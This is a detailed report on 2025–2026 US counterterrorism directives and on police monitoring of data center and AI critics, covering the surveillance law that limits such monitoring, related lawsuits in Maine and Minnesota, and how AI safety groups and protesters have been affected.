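The White House released a 16-page counterterrorism strategy on 6 May 2026. It names three main kinds of terrorist group: drug cartels and gangs, Islamists, and "violent left-wing extremists, including anarchists and anti-fascists." *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) quotes the strategy's promise that the government will not use its counterterrorism powers against Americans "who simply disagree with us."

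The Washington Times quotes a more aggressive passage, in which Trump wrote that officials would "map" violent, anti-American and anarchist groups at home and "identify their membership." Officials can carry out this plan and keep the promise only if they can tell which groups are violent. That is hard with a loose movement, where someone may share a slogan or a chat group with an arsonist without knowing about the arson.

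The administration argues that officials ignored left-wing violence for years. Sebastian Gorka, the White House counterterrorism director behind the strategy, called it common sense "based on reality not fake threats," according to The Intercept. Critics counter with figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which counted 152 right-wing attacks that killed 112 people and 35 left-wing attacks that killed 13 over the past decade.

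Supporters can cite the same institute's finding, reported in WNYC's *Rubio convenes countries on left-wing political violence*, that by early July 2025 there had been more left-wing than far-right attacks that year, for the first time in over 30 years. But left-wing extremists carried out 35 attacks in a decade, or three to four a year, so one or two incidents can change the result for half a year. The ten-year figures are better evidence of which movement has been deadlier. The recent rise in left-wing violence deserves attention, but it doesn't justify leaving the far right out of the strategy.

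Lawfare reports that Gorka said no when Breitbart, a conservative news site, asked him whether the country faced a terrorist threat from the violent far right. This is an odd position for a government that wants to protect data centers, because far-right extremists have repeatedly targeted the electric grid that data centers need to run.

### The July 2026 ministerial

On 16 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened a meeting in Washington on what the administration called the resurgence of political terrorism. Haas's *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'* (2026) reports that more than 65 countries sent representatives. In the White House's *Trump Administration Unleashes Global Campaign to Crush Radical Left Terrorism* (2026), Rubio complains of a "blind spot" about left-wing violence and warns that militants travel abroad to join each other's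 attacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promises to look for charities that launder money for terrorists or foreign governments.

At the meeting, Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, answered civil liberties complaints in advance. He argued that left-wing terrorists appeal to civil liberties dishonestly, to shield their violence. Some may do so, but an insincere person can still be right that agents broke the rules, and Miller's argument would give officials an excuse to dismiss true complaints.

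The day before the meeting, Klippenstein published State Department talking points for it in *Leak*. Officials were to say that violent far-left networks were converging with other extremists, including "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements," and that the department was "monitoring closely." Among the documents behind the administration's campaign against left-wing terrorism, only these talking points appear to name opposition to technology.

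The talking points are weak evidence that the administration is targeting ordinary critics of AI. The word "militant" limits the phrase, and the department deals mainly with foreign countries, where anarchists have burned a data center site in France and cut off power to part of Berlin. The published passages give no example of the convergence, though, and the White House's account of the meeting does not mention technology. The talking points also came after the May and June disclosures, so they cannot explain the monitoring described in those documents.

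At the same time, Rubio announced a visa policy covering foreign nationals who support violence by far-left terrorists "and other aligned groups," or who take part in "economic sabotage" against public or private property. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) reports that the policy relies on an existing law that lets the government refuse entry to people whose admission could seriously harm foreign policy.

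Klippenstein warned that "economic sabotage" could cover a broken window or a boycott. A broken window could qualify, but a boycott damages no property, so officials would have to read the term very broadly to include one. The policy does not apply to US citizens, but it could cause problems for a foreign environmental campaigner who once joined a blockade and now wants to speak at an American conference.

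On 26 August the State Department designated three groups in Europe as terrorist organizations, two of which advocate Palestinian rights, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper added that many security experts consider the administration's focus on the far left disproportionate.

### Prosecutions and surveillance

The best-known prosecution arose from a protest on 4 July 2025 at the Prairieland immigration detention center in Texas, during which someone shot and wounded a police officer. Bondi's memo describes the incident as an ambush by anti-fascists. Prosecutors charged defendants with giving material support to terrorists, which The Washington Times described as the first such charges against alleged members of antifa. The charges did not require a designated terrorist group, because one material support law applies to anyone who knowingly helps with certain violent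 crimes.

In May 2026, defendants were due to be sentenced the following month. Haas wrote in July that the Justice Department had sent some activists to prison for decades, probably referring at least partly to this case. The shooting happened almost three months before NSPM-7, and police would have investigated it under any president. The directive is more likely to have influenced prosecutors' decisions to bring terrorism charges and how many of the people present they charged.

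In June 2026, the Justice Department charged 15 activists with conspiring to impede federal officers during an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis. Prosecutors say the activists used blockades and messaging apps to disrupt the operation, while their supporters say the government is stretching conspiracy law to punish dissent, according to IBTimes UK. There appears to be no verdict yet. Homeland Security agents in Minneapolis reportedly used facial recognition on people who followed and filmed them. Protesters elsewhere have sued over databases they believe contain their names.

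Administration officials quickly called Renee Good and Alex Pretti domestic terrorists after federal agents killed the two US citizens in Minneapolis. Klippenstein reports that nearly every official later backed away from the claim. The episode is a reason to doubt that agencies will always apply the legal definition carefully, even in fatal cases that draw national attention.

The FBI also set up the NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center, which looks for domestic terrorists with the motives listed in NSPM-7. According to the budget request, which Klippenstein quotes, the center combines intelligence with financial analysis to find suspects "proactively." The request lists ten motives, which closely follow Trump's wording and do not include opposition to technology.

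The bureau's Threat Screening Center, which manages the terrorist watch list, is now helping to carry out the directive, according to Klippenstein's *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7*. When Trump took office, the list held about 1.1 million people, of whom fewer than 6,000 were US citizens or permanent residents. The FBI has reportedly looked for AI tools to help with the list. The criteria for inclusion are secret, so an opponent of AI cannot find out whether an algorithm or an analyst has put them on it.

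None of these operations is known to involve critics of AI or data centers. The closest cases are the firebombing of Sam Altman's home and the alleged plot against the White House fight night. Neither investigation seems to have depended on NSPM-7, since firebombing a house and plotting to murder the president were already serious federal crimes when Trump signed it.

### The warning about foreign agents

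The administration came closest to threatening AI's critics in September 2026, when its accusation concerned China rather than terrorism. On 14 September Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. He warned "Traitors" to beware. Two days later the Justice Department reminded the public that people who act for a foreign government must register or notify the authorities, and that failing to do so can bring up to five years in prison.

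In June Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already urged the department to investigate a foreign network, led by the Chinese Communist Party, that was allegedly manipulating opinion on data centers. Cotton (2026) conceded that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources. In a July House letter, Gooden (2026) had also asked whether groups that campaign on AI were properly disclosing money from hostile countries.

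Klippenstein wrote that the Justice Department had told anyone publicly furthering the "goals" of a foreign power to notify the government or risk arrest, but he left out the most important condition. The notice, which The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents* quotes, is about people acting at a foreign government's "direction or control." If a woman in Ohio helps to stop a data center and an official in Beijing welcomes the result, she is not his agent and does not have to register, because he did not direct her.

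The department named no protest, did not mention AI and promised not to interfere with free speech. But it issued the warning two days after the president had called opponents of data centers a conspiracy that pleases China, and it chose public demonstrations as its example. Klippenstein's suspicion about the intended audience is therefore reasonable, even though he misdescribed the law. Izant and Turgeon (2026), in *DOJ's Unusual Warning Puts Protests In FARA Crosshairs*, also connected the notice with protests. (FARA is the Foreign Agents Registration Act, one of the two laws in the notice.)

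NSPM-7 links the two accusations because it orders investigations of organizations with close foreign ties that violate FARA by supporting groups that encourage domestic terrorism. If officials came to believe that foreign money was paying for sabotage of data centers, terrorism investigators would already have instructions to look into it. No prosecutor appears to have brought such a case by early December 2026.

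### Whether the directives caused the monitoring

WIRED's statement that the monitoring "follows" NSPM-7 could mean that it came later or that it came as a result. The dates contradict the first reading for at least part of the material:

| Date | Presidential or federal directive | Monitoring of AI's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | SITE sends out bulletins on a "neo-Luddite" chat group |
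| March 2025 | | RANE offers a federal regulator a study of anti-technology sentiment |
| 25 September 2025 | NSPM-7 | |
| 4 December 2025 | Bondi's memo | Apparent date of the Philadelphia bulletin |
| April 2026 | | Capitol Police note |
| 6 May 2026 | Counterterrorism strategy | |
| 16 July 2026 | Ministerial on political terrorism | |

NSPM-7 cannot have prompted SITE's bulletins or RANE's offer. It could have influenced the Philadelphia bulletin, which came ten weeks later. Bondi's memo almost certainly did not influence that bulletin, since both seem to date from the same day. The undated NYPD report could have come before or after NSPM-7.

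The reports are also hard to attribute simply to White House orders, because city police and regional fusion centers wrote most of the published material and the Capitol Police do not answer to the president. No published passage from any of the disclosed reports appears to cite NSPM-7 or the documents that followed it, and Philadelphia's analysts did not list them as sources. The Capitol Police had their own reason for writing, because someone had just shot at a councilman's home.

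In 2025, the NYPD worked with the FBI to watch a Signal chat in which volunteers organized visits to public immigration hearings. WIRED mentions this as background to the new strategy, but the monitoring appears to have happened in the spring, months before Trump signed NSPM-7. Shortly after Kirk's death, and apparently about a week before the signing, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress about a 300 percent increase in domestic terrorism investigations.

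There is better evidence that NSPM-7 has encouraged local police since then. In *Trump's New Red Scare Is Coming to State and Local Police*, Boguslaw (2026) reported in April on internal emails in which the FBI instructed state and local forces on enforcing the president's crackdown. As he describes them, the emails concern left-wing dissent, and he does not report that they mention AI. But they show White House policy directly reaching the forces that staff the fusion centers, which wrote about data centers.

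Federal grants could also encourage fusion centers to describe local disputes as possible sources of extremism. The centers depend partly on these grants, and both NSPM-7 and Bondi's memo favor grants for police work on domestic terrorism. NSPM-7 also gives analysts a new reason to notice certain sources. Philadelphia's bulletin quoted a blog called Philly Anti-Capitalist, whose name matches one of the beliefs the directive lists, though the analysts described its readers with the older term "anarchist extremist."

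If all of WIRED's 1,000 pages were dated, readers could count the reports on technology before and after September 2025. An increase would not prove that the directives caused it, since protests against data centers also grew in that period and their supporters were attacked for the first time. Stronger evidence would be a report that cites NSPM-7 as the reason for collecting information, or signs that centers wrote more about AI's opponents after receiving the FBI's instructions. Without either, the most likely explanation is that local analysts and private firms had already begun this work and the directives gave them more reason to continue. If so, repealing NSPM-7 would probably not end the monitoring.

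## Legal limits on monitoring political speech, and how they are enforced

Directives such as NSPM-7 cannot override the Constitution or an act of Congress, but those laws restrict punishing speech much more than reading it. An officer generally needs a better reason to keep a record on someone than to read that person's public posts, and a better one still to open an investigation. A prosecutor generally needs an even stronger reason to bring charges. Most of the published passages about AI's critics describe reading and record-keeping, where the rules are weakest.

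### Reading posts and attending meetings

Police do not need a warrant to read public posts. The Fourth Amendment protects what people reasonably expect to be private, and courts have generally held that public posts do not qualify. Officers can also attend open council meetings. The First Amendment forbids them from singling someone out as punishment for an opinion, but that person would have to prove that this was the motive for the monitoring.

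Some agencies have stricter rules of their own. Under 2017 guidelines, analysts in DHS's intelligence office need a "reasonable belief" that collecting information serves one of the office's missions, which include terrorism and threats to critical infrastructure. They may not collect it for the "sole purpose" of monitoring activity that the First Amendment protects. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *DHS's Politicized Targeting of Activists in Atlanta, Georgia* (2023), a letter to Congress from four civil liberties groups, objects that analysts do not have to document their reasons. If an analyst collected complaints about utility bills and later said he was protecting power plants, a reviewer would have little to check his claim against.

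The NYPD follows the Handschu rules, which come from a 1971 lawsuit over police spying on political groups. A court approved them in 1985, loosened them in 2003 after the September 11 attacks, and approved tighter rules in 2017 after Muslim New Yorkers sued over surveillance. Officers may research a topic online and write general assessments of terrorism, but they usually may not search for people by name as part of that research. They may attend public events to look for terrorist activity, but may keep what they learn only if it relates to possible terrorism or other crime.

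The NYPD's five-year forecast about AI seems to comply with the rules because it was a general assessment. The department would violate them if it kept a file on New Yorkers who had only spoken against a data center. The rules also work only if the department follows them, and in 2016 its inspector general found that more than half of the investigations he reviewed had continued after their authorization expired.

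### Keeping a record on someone

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal limit on keeping files on people's political speech. It bars federal agencies from keeping a record of how someone exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorizes it or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. The law enforcement exception is broad. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it does not bind city police, state fusion centers or the Capitol Police.

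The FBI has lost a case over a document much like the ones disclosed in 2026. In 2004 its agents wrote a threat assessment of Antiwar.com, a news and opinion site, and its editors. One editor, Eric Garris, learned of it after the FBI released it under the Freedom of Information Act and someone put it online. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states ordered the FBI to expunge the assessment because it was not pertinent to any ongoing law enforcement activity. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had been more lenient in 1996, allowing an agency to keep a record that was pertinent when it was collected. The outcome of a similar lawsuit by an AI critic could therefore depend on which court hears it.

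Local police who share files through federally funded intelligence databases must follow a regulation called 28 CFR Part 23. Its central requirement, quoted by the Brennan Center, is "reasonable suspicion that the individual is involved in criminal conduct or activity." Reasonable suspicion means specific facts that point to a crime, which is more than a hunch but less than police need for an arrest. The regulation also bars files on a person's political views unless police reasonably suspect the person of a crime and the views relate directly to it. Agencies must delete entries after five years unless they can justify keeping them.

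Part 23 has two large gaps. First, it covers only files on particular people and organizations, so an analyst can write a bulletin about "anti-tech" sentiment in general without suspecting anyone. Second, suspicious activity reports need only be "reasonably indicative" of criminal planning, which the government treats as a lower standard than Part 23's. James Prigoff, the photographer questioned about a painted gas tank, and other plaintiffs challenged that standard and lost on appeal in 2019. An officer can therefore report a woman who photographed a data center's generators even if he lacks the facts to put her in a criminal intelligence file.

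### Opening an investigation

The FBI's lowest level of inquiry is an assessment. Under Justice Department guidelines issued in 2008, an agent can open one without any facts suggesting wrongdoing, as long as the assessment has a clear objective and an authorized purpose, such as preventing terrorism. The agent may then search public material, interview people, use informants and follow someone in public. A preliminary investigation requires information or an allegation that a crime or a national security threat may exist. A full investigation requires a specific factual basis, and agents can ask a court for a wiretap only at that stage.

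Agents may not open any of these solely because of protected speech. The word "solely", which also appears in Attorney General Pam Bondi's December 2025 memo, could in both places allow a case that starts with someone's opinions and adds one vague tip. The memo does not appear to have replaced the 2008 guidelines.

### Prosecuting speech

Prosecutors face much stricter limits than agencies that only monitor speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of taking revenge on the government. It held that the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Four years later the court applied this test to throw out the conviction of an antiwar protester who had said that the crowd would take the street "later," because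 he had at most urged illegal action at some indefinite time. The test usually protects someone who writes that people should burn down data centers, but not someone who shouts it to an angry crowd at the gate with gasoline at hand.

Threats are a separate category, because a threat can frighten its target even if nobody acts on it. *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) involved a man who had sent a singer hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages. The court held that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. Political exaggeration does not count as a threat. In 1969 the court sided with a young man who told a rally that if the Army gave him a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson.

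These tests apply equally to cases labeled terrorism. The federal definition of domestic terrorism requires a crime dangerous to human life and an apparent intent to intimidate civilians or to influence the government by intimidation or certain violent acts. Domestic terrorism is not a separate federal offense, but a terrorist motive can lengthen the sentence for arson, bombing and some other offenses.

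Some states make domestic terrorism a crime, and Georgia used its law against opponents of the "Cop City" police training center. Georgia's prosecutors also obtained a racketeering indictment of 61 people. DHS terrorism bulletins have no legal force of their own, but according to the Center for Constitutional Rights letter, the indictment cited a claim from one about the protesters' hostility to the police. In 2025, after the defendants had faced the racketeering charges for two years, a judge ruled that the state's attorney general had lacked the authority to bring them.

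### Three disclosed examples

The table shows how these rules might apply to a social media post in the Capitol Police note, the sabotage meme in the Philadelphia bulletin and the Virginia budget meetings that analysts logged. No court has ruled on any of these three examples, so the answers are estimates.

| | Post warning of "thousands more rounds" | Meme about feeling obliged to sabotage data centers | Budget meeting where residents oppose a data center |
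|---|---|---|---|
| May police read it or attend? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May they keep a file on the person? | Probably | Probably not, without other evidence | No |
| May they investigate? | Yes | Briefly, to see whether there is a plan | No |
| Could prosecutors charge the person? | Possibly | Almost certainly not | No |

The post that predicted violence if politicians kept voting for data centers is the hardest to classify. It is not incitement, because it does not call for anything immediate. It could be a threat, if the author meant to shoot at politicians or knew that politicians might think so, or it could be a prediction about what other people would do. Detectives are allowed to investigate which it is, although the Capitol Police judged that the post was not an actionable threat.

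The meme expresses a feeling, names no time or place and was widely copied, so it is poor evidence of what any one person intended. Philadelphia's analysts could lawfully describe it in a bulletin without naming anyone. If a commenter had seriously proposed a particular site as a target, police would have had a reason to look into that person.

The legal question about the meetings is whether the analysts recorded more than they needed to plan for a crowd. A list of speakers and their opinions would probably violate Part 23 if an analyst put it in a database the regulation covers, because opposing a data center is not evidence of a crime. If the list were in an ordinary email or daily summary instead, the center might argue that Part 23 did not apply.

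### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor the Justice Department appears to have changed Part 23 or the Privacy Act's limit on political records in 2025 or 2026, and the Handschu rules also appear unchanged. The known changes were to DHS's internal policies and oversight. In early 2025, its intelligence office dropped a ban on collecting intelligence about people solely because of their sexual orientation or gender identity, but nothing public suggests that it also dropped the rule on protected speech.

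According to a lawsuit reported by Government Executive (2026), DHS removed its 2023 policy on facial recognition from its website during President Trump's first month back in office. DHS has cited a 2019 memo on First Amendment activity in court as its current policy, but Mother Jones (2026) found the memo marked "Archived" on the department's website. The label does not prove that DHS repealed the memo, but an agent who saw it could reasonably wonder whether the memo still applied. DHS has also dismantled its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which used to investigate complaints from the public, so people who think an analyst has broken the rules now have more reason to go to court.

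### Why these cases are hard to bring

To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy, a requirement called standing. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the Army for collecting information on civilian protests. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, holding that they had to show a specific harm or a threat of one, and that feeling deterred from speaking by the mere existence of a surveillance program was not enough.

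An appeals court applied *Laird* to the Philadelphia police in 1975, after Quakers and other activists sued over files the department kept on demonstrators. The court held that the plaintiffs could not sue merely because police had photographed them at public events and shared the files with other law enforcement agencies, but could sue because police had named some of them on national television and had allegedly given information to people outside law enforcement. On that reasoning, a data center opponent in Philadelphia would have a stronger case if police gave her name to the developer than if they sent it to 80 fusion centers.

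Discrimination can also give people standing. In 2015 the same appeals court let Muslims in New Jersey sue the NYPD for allegedly surveilling them because of their religion, since unequal treatment was itself an injury. AI critics might try a similar argument about their political views, but they would have to show that police chose them for those views and not because of the April attacks.

Secrecy makes these limits harder to enforce. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a foreign surveillance program by lawyers and journalists who could not show that the government was "certainly" about to intercept their messages. People seldom know that an analyst has written about them, and agencies can refuse requests for law enforcement files. A person who needs such a file to bring a case may therefore be unable to get it without a court order.

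### The Maine case

Lawsuits over immigration enforcement show how plaintiffs can get past that obstacle. In January 2026 federal agents made arrests in Maine during "Operation Catch of the Day." Two Portland residents, Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, recorded them on separate days. One agent told Hilton that she would be on a "domestic terrorist watchlist." When Fagan asked another agent why he was taking down her details, he replied, "Cause we have a nice little database."

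Both women sued DHS in February and asked for an emergency order to stop agents from keeping their personal data or threatening them. DHS answered that the agents had made "empty threats" that violated its policy and that a search of its databases had found neither woman's information. In its March ruling, *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine noted that DHS had been careful not to deny having a database of protesters. DHS had said only that these two plaintiffs were not in one.

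The court still refused the order. It found the women's accounts credible, but it would not infer a department-wide policy from two encounters. A Los Angeles court had found an unofficial policy of retaliation, relying on nearly 50 statements from journalists, observers and protesters. The Maine plaintiffs also had to show a real and immediate threat that agents would do the same to them again. Their lawyer said they had passed up chances to observe arrests, but had not put that in evidence. The court also found a general ban on retaliating against peaceful observers too vague for agents to follow. It said later evidence might change its view of whether a policy existed.

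The plaintiffs have since obtained some of that evidence, according to Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October by the advocacy group and law firms representing them. They could question agents from only two of the 24 teams sent to Maine. One of those agents had phoned another observer, Carlyn Williams, to warn her that she could be put on a terrorism watchlist, and had created a record on her in an investigative database. According to the motion, that record later led border officers to detain Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos. Both have joined the lawsuit and stopped observing immigration agents.

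The motion also describes agents leading observers' cars to the observers' own homes. When one team reported doing something similar, the operation's command center replied, "Take em home." A witness chosen to speak for the government testified that agents are allowed to do this, and that threatening someone with a terrorist designation could be appropriate. This is the plaintiffs' account, and some of the evidence is under seal. If it is accurate, it undermines DHS's claim that a few agents were breaking the rules.

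Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* reports that the records are in Investigative Case Management, a system built by the data company Palantir, and that agents labeled some people "Professional Protestor." A DHS spokesperson called the case "meritless" and denied that the department has a database that tracks domestic terrorists. That denial could be literally true even if agents put notes on observers into a general investigations database, including the note that Williams says led to her detention.

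The plaintiffs now seek narrower orders than they did in February. They ask the court to archive Williams's record without its label, to stop the government from using against them data it collected because of their protected activity, and to ban the watchlist threats and the drives to observers' homes. According to Protect Democracy's case page, *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), they filed their last written argument on 16 October. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

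### Minnesota and the national lawsuits

Observers in Minnesota won a court order on 16 January, when federal judge Katherine Menendez barred agents from detaining or tear-gassing peaceful protesters. She also ruled that following agents at a safe distance was not enough to justify a traffic stop (Los Angeles Times, *Judge rules federal agents in Minneapolis immigration operation can’t detain or tear-gas*, 2026). Five days later an appeals court suspended the order, objecting, among other things, that it protected people who were not plaintiffs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

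In September, Menendez dismissed the case after DHS argued that the operation had ended and that the plaintiffs no longer faced imminent harm, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit alleging ICE agents violated protesters' constitutional rights during Operation Metro Surge dismissed*. The plaintiffs had also asked the government to erase its records about them, which it could still have after the operation ended.

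Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that carries out most immigration arrests, kept an "Agitator Log." USA Today obtained it by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The log has 60 entries from the spring of 2026, in which officers recorded cars, license plates and what the drivers had done. Some entries describe aggressive driving, which police can properly record, but others contain little more than a note that someone followed an officer. ICE's then director, Todd Lyons, had told Congress in February that there was "no database for protesters."

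Lyons wrote to members of Congress in April that ICE keeps information only on protesters whose actions go beyond protected speech, for example by threatening officers or interfering with their work. Michigan Public (2026) reported that civil liberties experts read the letter as the clearest admission yet that ICE may routinely keep records on people it has not arrested. The dispute is partly about what counts as interference, because an officer who considers being followed interference can log almost any observer and still believe he is obeying the rule.

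Michael Khalili, a Minneapolis observer, recognized his car in the log. He had already learned from state records that police and other agencies had looked up his license or plates 55 times since March, compared with twice before he began observing. The government had also revoked his membership in Global Entry, a program for faster border checks, the day after agents photographed him, and restored it when a journalist asked about it. The activists in *Laird* could not show specific harms like these, but the timing alone does not prove that the government acted because Khalili had been observing.

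Khalili and the advocacy group Common Cause sued DHS, the Justice Department and the FBI on 10 September. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit challenges intimidation of DHS observers across the country* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the broadest such case so far, with incidents from several states. The plaintiffs cite NSPM-7 as evidence of a national policy of retaliation. If a court agreed, the ruling could help other groups that the government associates with domestic terrorism.

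Another lawsuit relies more on the rules about records. According to EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration’s Secret Tracking of People* (2026), the privacy group and three observers accuse DHS of violating the Privacy Act by keeping records of lawful observation. They also argue that DHS adopted its policy without following the required procedures. An AI critic who found her name in a federal file could use this approach to challenge the record without proving that officials wanted to punish her, but she would still have to show that she had been harmed. Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a major ruling yet.

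Criminal cases can also expose monitoring. In August, a filing in the prosecution of 15 Minnesota activists contained more than 200 pages of undercover agents' notes and photographs, according to States Newsroom's *New court filings reveal more details of undercover agents’ surveillance* (2026). The ACLU of Minnesota, which represented the plaintiffs in the dismissed lawsuit, says federal records show that agents infiltrated neighborhood meetings and wrote down participants' names. Such infiltration is considerably more intrusive than anything described in the published passages about data center meetings.

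### Oversight of the monitoring of AI's critics

No one appears to have sued over the monitoring of AI or data center opponents. No inspector general is known to have opened a review of it, and no public letter from a member of Congress appears to object to it. The known records requests came mainly from journalists, including the requests that produced some of WIRED's documents. The best-known congressional letters, such as Senator Tom Cotton's about foreign influence, ask for more scrutiny of opposition to data centers.

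A lawsuit would be difficult on the evidence published so far. None of the quoted passages names an ordinary resident who opposed a data center, and nobody is known to have lost a job, travel privileges or anything else because of the reports. More Perfect Union, the news organization whose video SITE flagged, knows that it appears in the files. But the Privacy Act protects only individuals, so the organization could not use it, though a journalist named in a federal record could.

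Residents of Arlington or Fairfax County could start with a public records request, which is easier than suing. Under Virginia's public records law, they could ask for everything the Northern Virginia center wrote about their budget meetings. The center could withhold some of it as criminal intelligence, but it would have to explain why a discussion of the county budget belonged in that category.

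## Effects on data center opponents and AI safety activists

Most people who oppose a data center will never learn whether a police analyst has written about them. News of the monitoring could still make them less willing to speak at a hearing or join a group. Police arrested dozens of data center opponents in 2026, but nothing published connects the arrests to the disclosed reports. Opposition has kept growing, and nobody appears to have measured how many people stayed silent because of the monitoring.

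### Whom the documents describe

The people in the disclosed documents have very different aims.

| Group | What they want | How the documents treat them |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | To stop or change one project | Analysts logged budget meetings in Virginia and listed boycotts and complaints about bills in Philadelphia |
| Labor and environmental campaigns | To protect jobs, water or air | The Capitol Police listed lost jobs and environmental damage as grievances, and a Pennsylvania center warned of "environmental extremists" |
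| AI safety groups | To pause or regulate the most powerful AI | No published passage names one, but the NYPD described a similar fear |
| Advocates of sabotage | To disable data centers or bring down industrial society | Analysts cited an anarchist blog, an image board and a "neo-Luddite" chat group |

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are among the best-known organizations that warn AI could cause human extinction. The NYPD came closest to describing them in its account of the Zizians, which WIRED quoted and the conservative site PJ Media reprinted in *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'*. The analysts wrote that the Zizians wanted people to devote themselves to ensuring AI's "compliance with human morality," which is how many AI safety researchers would describe their own jobs.

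The label "anti-tech" fits these organizations poorly. A commenter defending PauseAI under Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quoted the group's FAQ, which describes most members as techno-optimists. The commenter wrote that PauseAI opposes only artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most things people can.

The label fits advocates of sabotage much better than it fits residents worried about their electricity bills. One user of the chat group that SITE reported to police had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants, according to The New American. Philadelphia's analysts wrote that white supremacists had also agitated online against data centers, The Intercept reported. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, explains that advocates of sabotage want to shut down enough data centers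 to weaken AI and the surveillance and military systems that depend on it.

### How activists responded

PauseAI, Stop AI and MIRI do not appear to have commented publicly on the documents. PauseAI and Stop AI had already answered questions in April about Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, because he had used both groups' online forums.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." The group, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, said Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on its public Discord server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, though in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act," as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a separate organization, said it vets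 volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views.

Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to engage in illegal civil disobedience. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another leader of Stop AI during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, when the group said it had removed both founders in 2025 and remained committed to nonviolence.

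Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with the firebombing. This is the clearest published sign of fear inside an AI safety group, but it dates from six weeks before WIRED's article, and the members were worried about their reputation rather than police monitoring. Sizemore thought the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because organizing gives people "something other than violence to do."

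No AI safety group or data center coalition appears to have announced new security practices, event plans or rules on nonviolence in response to the disclosures. Some may have made changes privately, since an organization that fears surveillance has little reason to publish its precautions.

Political commentators on both the left and the right were more outspoken. *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, objected that the label lumps together worries about water, jobs and corporate power. In Blaze Media's *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes* (2026), the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz called the official warnings "gaslighting dressed up as intelligence work." He accused governments of silencing rural Americans, many of them in heavily Republican counties, to benefit technology companies.

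Other conservatives defended the police. PJ Media argued that radicals hide behind the plans of peaceful protesters, and that people on the right who join them will become "pawns," but it gave no example of this happening at a data center protest. City Journal's *Inside the Left's Anti-Data Center Movement* described socialist and anti-deportation groups using data centers to recruit ordinary Americans and create opportunities for "direct action." Recruiting people to a political cause is lawful, and activists use "direct action" to mean anything from a sit-in to sabotage, so the phrase proves little about violence.

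Daniel Boguslaw, who wrote the WIRED article, has encouraged activists to continue as before. He told Unruly Subjects that the government's biggest tool is fear, not prosecution, and that people who give in to paranoia do officials' work for them. He also said cities can end the agreements that let their officers join the FBI's terrorism task forces. San Francisco and Portland, Oregon, did so years before the disclosures, but no city appears to have left a task force or fusion center because of the monitoring of AI's critics.

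His advice is also relevant to how journalists describe the documents. Someone who reads that the FBI regards criticism of AI as terrorism may decide to stay home, although no published document supports that claim.

### Arrests, charges and police stops

The news site Futurism counted at least 37 arrests of data center protesters in 2026, plus 12 other confrontations in which police intervened, according to Tom's Hardware's *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting* (2026). Most of those arrested had behaved peacefully and broken minor rules. In many of the best-documented cases, the trouble began when a local official enforced the rules of a meeting.

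On 17 February, Darren Blanchard, a farmer in Claremore, Oklahoma, spoke a few seconds past his three-minute limit at a council meeting. The city had him arrested and charged him with trespassing, according to 404 Media's *Farmer Arrested for Speaking Too Long at Datacenter Town Hall*. Horowitz writes that Blanchard had stopped speaking and was handing the city manager a copy of his remarks.

In Emporia, Kansas, police dragged high school teacher Lux Claridge out of a meeting on 22 July for clapping and held Claridge for eight hours. Commissioners had warned the audience to stay quiet. 404 Media's *Charges Dropped Against Person Who Clapped at a City Data Center Meeting* reports that the city later dropped the charges, but had meanwhile moved its meetings online and ended public comment. It planned to let residents speak again on 2 September. The change kept all residents, not only Claridge,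 from addressing the commission in person for about six weeks.

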